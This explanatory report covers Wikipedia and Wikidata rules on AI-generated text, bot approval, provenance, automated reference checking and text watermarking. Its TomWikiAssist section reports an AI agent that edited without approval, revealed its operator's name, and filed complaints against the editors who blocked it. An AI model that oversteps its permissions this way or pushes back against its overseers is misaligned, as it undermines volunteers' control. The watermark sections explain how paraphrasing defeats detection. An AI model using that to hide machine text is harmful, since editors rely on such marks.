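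The guideline covers what goes into articles, so people can still use models to help find mistakes. Bayer, for instance, used a version of GPT-5 to look for errors in Wikipedia's daily featured articles, and carwilb reports that it flagged 56 possible errors in a month. An editor can check each one and write any correction without using any of the model's wording.

### Removing text without checking it

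A further guideline changes who has to check suspect text. Before it, an editor who wanted to clean up after a heavy chatbot user had to find out which of that person's contributions were wrong. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors undo a series of contributions without reviewing each one if three conditions hold:

- An administrator has blocked the contributor for AI use, the contributor is inactive or has disclosed AI use and agreed to the cleanup, or editors have agreed on a noticeboard that removal is appropriate.
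- If there is a block, the contributor has had time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal or discussion is in progress.
- The edits match the timing and pattern of others that are very likely machine-written.

If the contributor is the only significant author of an article, an editor can propose deleting the whole page. If no one objects within five days, an administrator deletes it. Anyone may restore removed text, but they must check all of it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

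This will remove some accurate text along with the errors, which seems reasonable when most of a person's footnotes fail. It could remove too much accurate text if the person used a chatbot only occasionally. The condition about timing and pattern partly protects that person's work, and it normally protects anything written before ChatGPT's release.

In August 2026, editors also amended G15 to cover "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages", according to the Signpost article *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026). The criterion's earlier title had referred to pages without human review. G15 now seems to depend on whether a model wrote the page rather than whether a person checked it, which brings it closer to the March ban. The amendment also added technical signs of machine writing. The editor who closed the discussion found it unclear how the rule should apply to program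 code and templates.

Since September 24, 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has by default warned people who paste longer passages with traces of certain chatbots. 林 notes that they can still keep the text, though the software prompts them for a reason.

### German, Ukrainian and other editions

German Wikipedia's editors banned AI-generated content about five weeks before English Wikipedia's editors did, but with much less agreement. Their vote ended on February 15, 2026, with 208 in favor and 108 against, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*. The rule covers discussion pages as well as articles, and repeat offenders risk a permanent block. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* lists machine translation, finding errors and research as exceptions.

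The Ukrainian edition followed in May with a rule close to the English one. InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) explains that editors may use a model to proofread their own text, and to translate if they know both languages and check the result carefully. They may also use one for tasks that don't produce article text, such as finding reliable sources.

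| | German | English | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in 2026 | February, 208 to 108 | March, 40 to 2 | May |
| Generating article text with a model | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Help with an editor's own text | Finding errors | Suggested refinements, with no new content | Proofreading |
| Machine translation | Allowed | Allowed for editors skilled in both languages who check the sources | Allowed for editors who know both languages and check the result |

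The three rules are more alike than one would expect from the votes on them. They differ mainly on rewording. The German ban also covers text edited with a model, while English Wikipedia lets editors accept a chatbot's smoother version of a sentence.

When the German vote ended, The Decoder contrasted the result with the less restrictive approach of other editions and the Wikimedia Foundation. The English edition was then one of the more permissive, because it barred machine-written new articles but let editors add reviewed machine-written text to existing ones. That contrast disappeared within weeks. Editions still differ in their rules and in their capacity to enforce them. According to 林, the Chinese edition's page for an AI cleanup project dates only from September 29, 2026, and was still a placeholder in October.

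### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, while the November guideline was still in force, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and forecasting. It also created several new articles, including one on Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the future. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the case, calls the Long Bets article a competent summary that might have passed a casual review. But volunteers who check new articles recognized the writing as machine-made and raised the problem on March 6.

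When editors asked, the account replied that it was an AI agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. It then disclosed this on its user page, where it also accepted responsibility for checking its sources. According to ForkLog, Lebleu blocked the account under the rule against unregistered bots.

A few days later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked what it was for. The agent answered at length on its own discussion page, where blocked accounts can usually still write, and gave the full name of its supposed operator, which no one had asked for. After another confrontation, it posted a formal complaint that editors had broken Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment. Editors then stopped it from writing on that page too, and it published its version of events on a blog.

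Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of a financial firm, operated the agent. Gizmodo quotes him telling 404 Media that "a bunch of important stuff" was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it.

The bot policy already prohibited what TomWikiAssist did. The policy counts any agent that edits without a person directing it as a bot, whatever its speed, and Jacobs's agent had no approval. It probably couldn't have gotten approval for such an open-ended job, because a request has to state precisely what the bot will do, and an agent that chooses its own subjects decides that as it works. The policy also normally bars unsupervised bots from correcting spelling, and writing articles depends far more on context.

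Enforcement was difficult. Editors had been discussing AI agents since mid-February, in a thread with more than 140 comments. Some argued that the rule against bot-like editing already covered them. Others replied that the rule was a response to speed and volume, and that an agent can edit at a human pace. TomWikiAssist edited at that pace, but volunteers noticed it because of its writing style and because it created new articles, which they routinely check. An agent that added one sentence a day to old articles would get much less attention.

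It was also unclear who was responsible. Wikipedia strictly forbids users from revealing each other's identities, but here a program published a person's name, and editors couldn't immediately tell whether the name was right. The approval process avoids this problem by linking a bot to its operator's Wikipedia account, which doesn't have to carry a real name, but it only covers operators who apply.

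Some editors suspected that TomWikiAssist was a person pretending to be an agent. One pointed out that this made no practical difference, since they would handle both the same way. On March 19, editors reported another suspected agent, which had made machine-written edits to various articles and ignored warnings. It stopped without an argument, and an administrator blocked it.

The ban on generating article text with AI passed the next day. According to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, TomWikiAssist did not cause the ban, but people will probably remember it that way because of the timing. Lebleu did have agents in mind, and told Adair that one can "run wild 24 hours per day" and do damage on a larger scale than a person with a chatbot.

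### The argument over a ban

The best argument for a ban is that machine-written text takes much longer to check than to produce. A chatbot writes an article in about a minute, while checking its footnotes can take five hours. Allowing only text that the contributor has reviewed doesn't save volunteers this work, because they can't tell whether the review happened without repeating at least part of it.

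If volunteers received 100 machine-written articles like those in Wiki Education's audit, and 30 were sound, checking every footnote would take 500 hours, or almost 17 hours for each sound article. Many experienced editors could write a sound article themselves in that time.

This calculation somewhat overstates the time reviewed use takes, because volunteers can stop checking a bad article early. When nearly every footnote fails, checking three is usually enough to reject the article, which takes half an hour. Volunteers would then spend 35 hours on the 70 bad articles and 150 hours on the 30 sound ones, or about six hours per sound article. That figure will fall further if newer models make fewer mistakes. Even so, volunteers would spend hours checking articles that each took the contributor a few minutes. Presumptive removal addresses this by requiring whoever wants to keep the text to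 check it.

People who favor reviewed use answer that editors should judge the text rather than the tool that produced it. Verifiability applies to every sentence, and a false date does the same harm whether a person or a machine invented it. Some machine-written articles on genes and fungi had good references. A ban treats them like a chatbot essay that a student submitted without reading, and readers lose accurate articles that perhaps nobody else will write.

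Some supporters value human authorship in itself. Barkeep49, an editor who wrote an early essay on Wikipedia's problems with AI, told Adair that "it's important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans". IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes Lebleu's interest in preserving a human-written core.

There is also a practical reason to want human authors, since a chatbot can't provide independent support for an article it wrote. That argument is much weaker once somebody has checked the footnotes.

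Critics of the German ban considered it largely unenforceable because AI detectors are unreliable, according to The Decoder. A ban also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. Disclosure made TomWikiAssist easier to block, whereas the failed proposal would have made disclosure a condition for keeping the text.

Still, a rule can work even if some violations go undetected. Pangram flagged less student work after Wiki Education's warnings, which suggests that many people will comply once they know what others expect, though some students may instead have switched to models whose text Pangram misses. Hannah Clover, Wikimedian of the Year in 2024, praised the English guideline for being simple and clear, which matters if most people who break it are well-meaning newcomers.

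The rules can also lead to wrongful accusations. A critic of the English and German rules wrote in the online discussion *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?* that several editors had reportedly left the German edition after others attacked them unfairly over suspected AI use. The post gives no names or numbers, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. But losing even a few experienced editors would hurt an encyclopedia that relies on them to find errors. Others want stricter rules, including David Lovett, a veteran editor who told Adair that the English rule doesn't go far enough.

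Jimmy Wales also opposes letting models edit articles, as Kitson reported in June 2026, but he has been more willing than many editors to let AI help with reviewing. In August 2025, editors rejected his proposal for AI review after ChatGPT failed a basic test of Wikipedia's policies, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025).

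## How does Wikidata control bots and record where a statement came from?

The bans on machine-written text that Wikipedia's editors adopted in 2026 apply to prose, and Wikidata contains hardly any. It holds about 1.5 billion statements, according to *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024), and bots have been adding to them almost since the project began in 2012. Wikidata's editors make their own rules, approve bots task by task, and record a statement's origin in a form that software can read.

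### The parts of a statement

In the Corrow example, a bot copied the wrong opening date, 1887, from Wikipedia into Wikidata. Suppose an editor later finds the right year in the county's register of bridges and adds it. Wikidata's entry for the bridge then has two statements about the same fact:

| Part | What it holds | The bot's statement | The editor's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | The subject, under a permanent number that starts with Q | Corrow footbridge | Corrow footbridge |
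| Property | The kind of fact, under a number that starts with P | Date of official opening | Date of official opening |
| Value | The fact itself | 1887 | 1897 |
| Qualifier | An optional detail that limits or explains the value | None | Applies to part: main span |
| Rank | Preferred, normal or deprecated | Normal | Preferred |
| Reference | Where the value came from | Imported from Wikimedia project: English Wikipedia | Stated in: county bridge register, page 14 |

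The editor doesn't have to delete 1887. Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* that Wikidata lets conflicting claims coexist as long as each has a reference. Editors therefore argue less about which claim is true than about whether its sources are relevant and reliable. The editor could also keep 1887 on record but mark it as an error by changing its rank to deprecated.

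Under Wikidata's verifiability policy, nearly every statement should have a reference, and whoever adds, changes or restores a statement is responsible for supplying it. The Bulgarian version of Wikidata's help page on sources, *Help:Източници*, lists three exceptions: undisputed common knowledge, links to outside databases where anyone can check the entry, and items that are their own source, as a novel is for its author's name.

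Wikidata stores each reference as a separate record linked to every statement it supports. Amaral and colleagues give the example of the painter Diego Velázquez, whose dates of birth and death share one reference to a Spanish biographical dictionary. If editors discover that a newspaper took its facts from Wikipedia, they can list the statements that cite the newspaper with a single query, which is much easier than searching the footnotes of articles.

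### What the provenance properties record

A reference is built from properties too, and they don't all provide the same kind of support.

| Property | What it records | Corrow example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in | A publication or database that contains the claim | The county bridge register | The publication |
| Reference URL | A web page that contains the claim | The local newspaper's article | The page |
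| Imported from Wikimedia project | The Wikimedia site a tool copied from | English Wikipedia | Only whatever the article itself cites |
| Inferred from | Another Wikidata item that implies the value | The bridge's country, inferred from the item for the village | The other item and its references |
| Based on heuristic | The method that produced the value | Record linkage | The method, but no source for the fact |

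*Source code for soweego.ingester.wikidata_bot* (Fossati, 2021) is the code of a working bot that matches people and works in Wikidata with entries in outside catalogs such as Discogs, a music database. When the bot links the singer Joey Ramone to his Discogs entry, its reference consists of "based on heuristic: artificial intelligence" and the date. When it adds that he was a member of the Ramones, the reference gives the heuristic as record linkage and also states that the claim is in Discogs, with the entry number so that a reader can look it up.

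The label "artificial intelligence" could cover both a program that matches records and a language model that recalls a date from its weights, though their errors would have little in common. A useful record would name the model, its version and any document it used.

Fossati's code also shows why deprecating an error can be better than deleting it. Before adding a value, the bot looks for the same value among the item's existing statements. If it finds the value, it adds only a reference. If an editor has deleted the value, the bot adds the statement again. If the editor has deprecated it instead, the bot finds it and doesn't add it again, although it may attach a new reference to the erroneous statement.

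### How an import closes a circle

A reference that only reads "imported from English Wikipedia" records where a bot found a claim, but adds no evidence beyond what the article had. Wikidata's help page on sources therefore tells editors not to count such statements as sourced, and to find the publication that the article cites instead. Wikidata's *imported from Wikimedia project (P143)* says the property is meant for automated tools, and that people adding a source by hand should normally use "stated in".

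Bots nonetheless produce many of these references, because Wikipedia is easy to copy from. On Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers organize their work, a participant in a discussion about importing monument data proposed "imported from: Wikipedia" as the default reference, with a permanent link to the version of the page. Editors would replace it once they had a better one. The permanent link lets a later reader see what the article contained at that moment and whether it had a footnote.

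Data also flows the other way. Wikipedia's *Wikidata/2018 Infobox RfC* (2018), a page from an editors' debate about infoboxes (the summary tables beside many articles), explains that people and bots can import statements from infoboxes in any language edition, and that infoboxes can in turn display statements from Wikidata. For the Corrow bridge, the circle could close like this:

1. A bot copies 1887 from the English infobox into Wikidata.
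2. An infobox in the Welsh edition takes its date from Wikidata.
3. Another bot imports the date from the Welsh edition and adds a second reference, "imported from Welsh Wikipedia", to the same statement.
4. An English editor who doubts the date finds it in Wikidata with two references, and in the Welsh article as well.

All of these copies come from one chatbot paragraph, so they don't change the odds that the date is right. The editor can discover this by reading the references closely, but a program that only counts references will miss it. One comparison of Wikidata with four other knowledge bases gave it a better score for trustworthiness, but as Amaral and colleagues point out, the comparison checked only that references existed.

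### Getting a bot approved

Wikidata's approval process resembles English Wikipedia's, except that the editors who join the discussion decide, with no equivalent of the Bot Approvals Group. Farda-Sarbas, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Approving Automation*, describe the steps:

1. The operator opens a public request that names the bot and its operator, describes the task and the source of its data, and links to the code.
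2. The operator often has to make between 50 and 250 test edits.
3. Editors discuss whether anybody needs the task and whether the bot performs it properly.
4. An administrator or bureaucrat closes the request. If editors have approved it, a bureaucrat gives the account a bot flag.
5. The operator lists the task on the bot's user page and makes a new request if it changes substantially.

The researchers examined 681 requests from October 2012 to mid-2018. Editors approved 600 of them, or 88%, with an average of five people taking part in each. Of the 81 that failed, 35 failed because the operator was inactive or didn't answer questions, and 14 because the operator withdrew. Editors rejected only six for lack of consensus and six because they didn't trust the operator.

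Editors commonly distrust a bot because its operator can't repair its mistakes. The three people behind ElphiBot_3 wanted to update links to Arabic Wikipedia, but editors turned them down, largely because they reversed the bot's errors by hand without fixing its program. Another bot, Phenobot, corrected species names using a database that editors considered unreliable. Editors had to ask for its faulty edits to be undone, and the operator then disappeared for two years.

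Editors can also be wary of a bot whose logic looks sound. ImplicatorBot would have added whatever followed from existing statements. If a woman's item listed a daughter, the bot would have added the mother to the daughter's item. Twenty-one editors joined the discussion, more than for any other request. Some feared that the bot would spread vandalism by deriving more false statements from a false one. Others feared that a change to a property would create a huge amount of repair work. The editors agreed that Wikidata needed the task done, but the operator, "sick and tired of the bickering", gave up.

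The approved bot tasks help explain why Wikidata has so many circular references. Wikipedia was the source for 263 tasks, about twice as many as all sources outside the Wikimedia projects combined (128), and the source was unclear for 107. Operators got approval to add claims 161 times but to add references only nine times. Some tasks that added claims presumably added references too, but few operators set out to improve the sourcing of existing claims.

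An early study that Farda-Sarbas and colleagues cite found that bots made 88% of all edits to Wikidata. That figure is too old to represent today's share, but it shows how differently Wikidata developed from English Wikipedia, where bots make at most about 16.5% of edits, according to *Machines in the Margins*. Wikidata's approval records also miss some automation. Another team searched edits recorded as human for signs of bots, such as editing speed and repetitive edit comments, and found more than a million bot edits, or 2% to 3% of the contributions. An AI agent that edited slowly and varied its comments would be harder to find that way.

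### Language models and mass edits

Wikidata's existing bot process covers every automatic or semi-automatic task a bot performs, including adding statements with a language model. The operator would have to specify the task and the source of the data, and other editors cannot open a model's memory to check a statement. A task that extracts dates from named documents would be much easier to approve, because editors could compare the test edits with the documents.

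A person can also have a chatbot write a long list of statements, then upload it with QuickStatements, a tool for making edits in batches. The edits appear under that person's account. Unless the person mentions the chatbot in the references, later editors have no direct way to learn that it was involved.

Wikidata's editors settle general questions about such practices through *Requests for comment*, discussions that an uninvolved person usually closes after about 30 days. The editors can draw on two earlier projects.

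On Wikimedia Commons, Wikidata's sister project for images, the Wikimedia Foundation ran a tool that suggested labels for pictures, which people accepted or rejected. The foundation shut the tool down after evaluating the results, and volunteers decided to undo its edits in bulk. According to Wikimedia Commons' *User:SchlurcherBot/Mass revert computer-aided tagging*, people had made 1,488,983 changes with it. A bot went through them all, skipping labels that somebody had already removed and users who had opted out. This was possible only because the volunteers could identify every edit made with the tool, which they couldn't do for statements that hundreds of people had pasted in from chatbots without saying so.

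The case also shows that having a person approve each suggestion is not enough if approving takes one click. Wikidata's *Primary sources tool* describes a tool that shows an editor a suggested statement with a preview of its source, and can disable the approve and reject buttons until the editor has opened the preview. An editor can still open the preview without reading it, but the evidence is on the screen when they decide.

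### How good are the references?

Amaral and colleagues judged references by three standards from Wikidata's guidelines. A relevant reference supports the claim or lets a reader conclude that it is true. An authoritative one comes from a source that Wikipedia's policy would treat as reliable. An easily accessible one lets people find and understand the information without much effort.

Researchers paid online workers to examine references in several languages. To assess relevance, the workers checked whether the source mentioned the statement's subject, property and value. To assess authority, the workers identified the type of author and publisher, such as a government or an academic journal, and the researchers then applied Wikipedia's policy themselves. The researchers did not ask workers whether they trusted a website, because the answers would partly reflect how familiar it was.

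Overall, the references were very relevant, authoritative, and fairly to very easy to access, with some variation between languages and types of reference. An earlier study, led in 2017 by Alessandro Piscopo, one of the same researchers, estimated that only 61% of references were both relevant and authoritative.

The two results contradict each other less than they appear to. Piscopo's team examined only English references that contained a web address. Across all languages, 60% of Wikidata's references contain one. The rest identify a source indirectly, such as by a database name and entry number, and Amaral and colleagues included those too. Requiring two qualities at once also lowers the score. If 80% of references were relevant and 76% were authoritative, and the two qualities were unrelated, only 61% would have both.

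Both studies predate ChatGPT, so neither can show how often chatbots now supply references that fail verification. They also examined only statements that had references.

Amaral and colleagues then trained programs to predict the quality of references across all of Wikidata, using only each reference's web address and its place in Wikidata's structure. The programs were reliable enough to assist people, and they are useful for finding bad websites. But because they don't read the page, they can't distinguish a newspaper article that gives the bridge's opening date from one on the same site that doesn't.

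### Software that reads the cited page

Wikidata is too large for volunteers to check by hand. At one minute per statement, checking all 1.5 billion statements would take each of the 24,000 people active in 2020 over a thousand hours. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) concludes that automatic checking is necessary to make sure that sources support the statements that cite them.

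One difficulty is that statements aren't sentences, while most software for comparing claims with text expects sentences. *WDV* (2022) provides a collection of Wikidata statements paired with ordinary sentences that express them, to help with this step. Its developers went on to build ProVe, which checks whether a cited page supports a statement. For the Corrow date, with the local newspaper as the source, it would work like this:

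1. The software downloads the newspaper page and divides its text into passages.
2. A language model turns the statement into a sentence, "The Corrow footbridge opened in 1887".
3. Another model scores how relevant each passage is to that sentence and keeps the best ones.
4. A further model decides whether each of those passages supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The software combines these decisions into a verdict on the reference.

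An editor can go straight to the passages behind the verdict, which saves most of the work. The software shouldn't remove references by itself, though, because it has the same problem with false alarms as AI detectors. If 5% of a million cited pages don't support their statements, a checker that judges 90% of both good and bad references correctly would flag 45,000 bad references and 95,000 good ones. A bot that deleted everything flagged would remove more than twice as many good references as bad ones.

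In the Corrow case, the software should correctly conclude that the newspaper supports 1887. This check detects failed verification, the fault Wiki Education found most often, but not circular sourcing. To detect circular sourcing, a program would also have to compare the newspaper's publication date with the page histories of Wikipedia and Wikidata.

*Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* uses a language model to judge statements against documents that software has retrieved. In one version, a query finds statements that should have a reference but lack one, and a web search looks for documents that might support them. In another, a person chooses a statement, and the software retrieves the references cited in the linked Wikipedia articles. The web search may find pages that copied the claim, as can happen when an editor looks for a source to answer a "citation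 needed" tag. The second version follows Wikidata's advice to go to the source that an article cites, but it inherits any circular citation already in the article.

### Where a Wikidata error goes next

An error in Wikidata can change many Wikipedia pages without anyone editing them. Route Fifty's *Building the bots that keep Wikipedia fresh* (2020) gives the example of a mayoral election, where pages about the city update the mayor's name automatically once the result is in Wikidata. A wrong result would spread the same way, and so would its correction.

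Estimates from 2020 indicated that 62% of articles across all Wikipedia editions drew on Wikidata, but that figure can overstate how much article text depends on it. On English Wikipedia, Isaac Johnson of the Wikimedia Foundation found that Wikidata affected the content of only about 5% of articles. Smaller editions have more reason to rely on it because they have fewer people to fill in infoboxes by hand.

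Outside Wikipedia, Google uses Wikidata in its Knowledge Graph, the database behind the fact panels beside its search results, and the voice assistants Siri and Alexa use it too. Pintscher (2025) adds in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, a paper on detecting vandalism in Wikidata, that Wikidata can help reduce factual errors in language models. That makes errors in Wikidata more serious, since developers may use a wrong date there to "correct" a model that had the right one.

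References tend to disappear when others reuse Wikidata's data. The Signpost (2015) noted that Wikidata's license lets anyone reuse its data without crediting it, whereas Freebase, the knowledge base that Google closed in favor of Wikidata, required attribution. A search panel can therefore show "Opened: 1887" without the reference, the rank or any mention of Wikidata. A journalist who copies the date from the panel has no reason to suspect that it came from Wikipedia.

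Since October 2025, the Wikidata Embedding Project has given language models a more direct route to this data. The project, run by the German Wikimedia chapter with two technology companies, lets people and programs search Wikidata by meaning. The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier…* (2025) reports that the team spent a year using a language model to turn 30 million entries into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The software also turns a question such as "Which old footbridges are near Corrow?" into a vector and returns the entries whose vectors are closest. Previously, a developer usually had to write a query in a specialized language and know which properties to ask for. The project also supports the Model Context Protocol, a standard that AI systems use to connect to outside data.

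This could make chatbots more accurate because they can look up facts instead of recalling them. How well it protects them from errors depends on what developers pass to the model. A model has good grounds for choosing 1897 if it receives both Corrow statements with their ranks and references, but it has to guess if it receives only the values. If a developer keeps a local copy of the entries to speed up searches, an editor's correction won't reach the chatbot until the developer updates the copy.

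## Can machine-written text be marked so that editors and model trainers can recognise it?

A Wikidata reference can record that a program produced a value. A sentence in a Wikipedia article has no such field, so a mark has to go in the page history, the page's code or the wording itself. Editors need the marks to decide what to check, and developers need them to choose training text months or years later, when most of the marks are gone.

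### Disclosure, banners and proposed tags

The simplest mark is a note in the edit summary, the short comment an editor can save with each change. Wikipedia's information page on large language models tells editors to mention there any use of a model to generate or modify text. The note relies on editors to disclose that use, and it is easy to overlook because it appears in the page history, not in the article.

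A warning banner is more visible. Any editor who suspects that an article contains chatbot text can put one at the top. The banner usually doesn't identify the doubtful sentences, and another editor can remove it without checking anything.

Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation requires a dedicated template on drafts that are raw machine translations. The template puts the page on a list for review and should be removed before the translation becomes an article, after which readers see no sign that a model was involved.

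MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, also attaches tags to edits in the page history. These mostly describe the interface, such as whether the person edited on a phone. *Labeling the Spectrum of AI Involvement* (Ahamed, Wang and Matthews, May 2026) proposes adding tags for AI use, from light polishing to unreviewed machine-written text. Editors would select them from a checklist when saving. They could use another tag to declare that they had used no AI.

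Ahamed and colleagues' own examples show that even an honest tag can understate what a model did. They had GPT-4 polish a rough paragraph about Bangladesh that blamed the former prime minister's resignation on corruption. The new version said she resigned "following widespread political pressure", which the original didn't mention, but they gave it their lightest tag and wrote that the model had introduced no new claims. In another example, the model made a promotional passage about a 3D camera company more neutral, but added that independent evaluations of its product were limited. Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing describes such remarks about missing sources as speculative and typical of chatbots.

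### Traces that chatbots leave behind

Chatbots also mark text by accident. Text copied from a chatbot's website often carries hidden HTML, the code that formats web pages. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Revisit HTML included in pastes from popular LLMs*, the HTML copied from ChatGPT at one point included the model's name, GPT-4o. The visual editor relies on these traces to warn about pasted chatbot text.

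These marks are easily lost. The copy buttons in ChatGPT and Claude produced plain text without them, and selecting only part of a paragraph usually removed them with any chatbot. Companies also keep changing the code, so developers would have to update the check perhaps once a quarter. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Introduce an LLM-specific version of Paste Check*, the developers accepted that the warning would miss some pasted text but still expected it to help newcomers and reviewers. A volunteer found that pasting from a phone's clipboard didn't trigger it.

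The hidden code doesn't stay in the article, so the software has to record it when someone pastes the text. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update Help:Edit check to include Paste Check* mentions a tag for edits that triggered the general warning about pasted text. The software adds this tag, so editors can't forget it, but it doesn't prove AI use, since people also paste their own notes.

Links can also indicate that a chatbot was used. ChatGPT adds a tracking tag with its name to some of the web addresses it supplies, and Wikipedia has an edit filter that checks for this tag. In March 2025, a volunteer writing in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[SPIKE] Investigate reliability of using UTM source to detect AI pastes* found that no other popular chatbot added such a tag by default. Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing now lists Copilot and Grok as doing so too.

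A tracking tag in a link proves that the link came from a chatbot, but not that the chatbot wrote the sentence citing it. One member of Wikimedia's editing team described asking ChatGPT to find sources for unsourced claims, checking the sources and pasting in the links. Those links carry the same tag as links in a chatbot paragraph that someone pasted in without reading. Anyone who notices the tag can delete it in a few seconds.

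### How a watermark works

A statistical watermark is a pattern in a model's choice of words that readers don't notice but a program can test for. The best-known one for text is SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain how it chooses each token:

1. The software combines a secret key with the previous four tokens to calculate a seed, a number that looks random.
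2. The seed determines a score of 0 or 1 for every possible next token in each round of a tournament. The same key and the same four tokens always give the same scores.
3. The model draws candidates using its normal probabilities. For three rounds it draws eight, and the same token can come up more than once.
4. The candidates compete in pairs. The one with the higher score goes through to the next round, and chance decides ties. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

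Averaged over all possible seeds, the watermark leaves each token's probability unchanged, so it shouldn't make the text worse. Google tested this on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and the rates of positive ratings with and without the watermark differed by 0.01%.

To test a text, a detector needs the key but not the model. It recalculates the scores and averages them. Human text should average about 0.5, because half of all scores are 1. Watermarked text should average higher, because the tournament favors tokens that score 1.

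The difference is easiest to calculate for a single round with two candidates. If both are the same token, the tournament has no effect, and the winner scores 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner scores 1 three-quarters of the time, because it scores 0 only when both candidates do. If the candidates differ half the time, the expected average is 0.625.

About 13% of 20-token human passages would reach that average by chance, compared with fewer than one in 3,000 human passages of 200 tokens. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which provide more evidence per token, although each extra round adds less. A single sentence about the Corrow bridge would still be very weak evidence.

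Predictable text is also hard to test. Suppose the next word is so predictable that the two candidates differ only 4% of the time. The expected average falls to 0.51, and about 40% of 200-token human passages would score at least that high. Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledges that the watermark works less well on factual answers. This is a serious drawback for an encyclopedia, where much of the text is names, dates and standard phrases.

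### What editing does to a watermark

Each seed depends on the previous four tokens, so replacing one token can spoil the evidence from that token and the four after it. Replacing every fifth token would leave nothing to detect. In practice, people edit less evenly, and Google DeepMind says the watermark survives cropping, a few changed words and mild paraphrasing.

Heavier rewriting weakens watermarks much more. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) cites a comparison of ten watermarks in which moderate paraphrasing cut SynthID's detection rate from 99.8% to 49.8%. One rewrite by ChatGPT reduced every method's detection rate to below 30%. In Tamim and Khan's own test, an open-source version of SynthID recognized only 6 of 30 unedited watermarked texts. Their detector classified most of the texts as uncertain, so its settings may partly explain the result.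 They also didn't test Google's own system.

Researchers have tried tying the watermark to a sentence's meaning. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) reports one such method, set to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked text. At its stronger setting, it detected 99.9% of unaltered watermarked texts after 200 tokens, but only 54.3% after paraphrasing, 52.1% after translation into German and 29.9% after translation into French. Those were the best translation results of any method compared. *VOW* (2026), which used the recent model GPT-5.6 Luna for some of its paraphrasing, found that no watermark it tested remained reliably detectable.

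An editor can also weaken the signal without changing any words, by adding a watermarked paragraph to a long article. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, list such mixing among the watermark's weaknesses. In the single-round example, 100 watermarked tokens with an average of 0.625, mixed with 900 human ones, would give the whole article an average of about 0.513. Wikipedia would therefore have to test new paragraphs separately.

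A strong score is good evidence that Gemini generated the wording, though Dathathri and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to forge the pattern. A strong score doesn't show whether the editor broke a rule, because a translation that Wikipedia allows would have the same watermark as a draft it bans. A low score proves very little, because the text may come from a company that doesn't use watermarks or from an open-weight model whose user has switched the watermark off.

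### Signed metadata

C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, keeps the mark separate from the content. A camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record of how it made or changed the file. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the content, so software can detect later changes. A valid signature proves who signed the record and that the content still matches it, but not that the content is true.

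Attaching a signed record of origin to a file suits photographs, as long as nobody strips out the record. It does little for encyclopedia articles, because copying a paragraph from a signed document normally leaves the record behind. Even if the signature were copied too, it would no longer match once an editor changed a word.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies since August 2, 2026 to mark the text, images, audio and video that their AI systems generate, in a form that software can read. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, gave companies until December 2, 2026 to comply for systems already on the market. Tamim and Khan quote the Act as requiring the marks to be reliable and robust "as far as this is technically feasible", which allows for the weaknesses of text watermarks. The duty doesn't cover systems that only assist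 with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user provides.

Article 50 also requires organizations to disclose machine-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act excludes personal, nonprofessional use from this duty, so it probably doesn't apply to an unpaid volunteer who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into Wikipedia. The volunteer also wouldn't have to preserve the mark that the chatbot's provider would have to add to the text.

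Even a business may find it hard to learn whether a model provider watermarks the text it supplies. In the forum post *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, the developer of a small European game explains that the European Commission's guidelines allow businesses to rely on the provider's mark. But the developer couldn't find out whether Google watermarks the text that Gemini sends to other companies' software through its API. Google DeepMind mentions only the Gemini app and website. An AI agent that edits Wikipedia would normally get its text through an API of this kind.

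China's labeling measures took effect on September 1, 2025. They require a visible label on machine-written text and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. A provider may omit the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labeling the text and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. The measures also prohibit maliciously removing labels. But as with C2PA, the hidden label is lost when someone copies only the words.

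### From the live page to the training file

Suppose the editor who added the wrong date for the Corrow bridge had been completely open about it. The edit summary reads "drafted with ChatGPT", the software has tagged the edit, and another editor has put a warning banner on the article. The footnote contains a link with ChatGPT's tracking tag. Here is what happens to these marks:

1. On the live page, readers see the banner and the footnote. The summary and the edit tag are in the page history.
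2. The standard dump has the current version of each article as wikitext, the code in which editors write. The banner appears there as the name of a template, and the footnote appears in full. The dump also gives the summary of the latest edit, so if someone has corrected a comma since, the disclosure is missing. Wikimedia publishes edit tags and the full history in separate files.
3. A cleaning script removes the code to leave readable prose, and the banner and footnote go with it.
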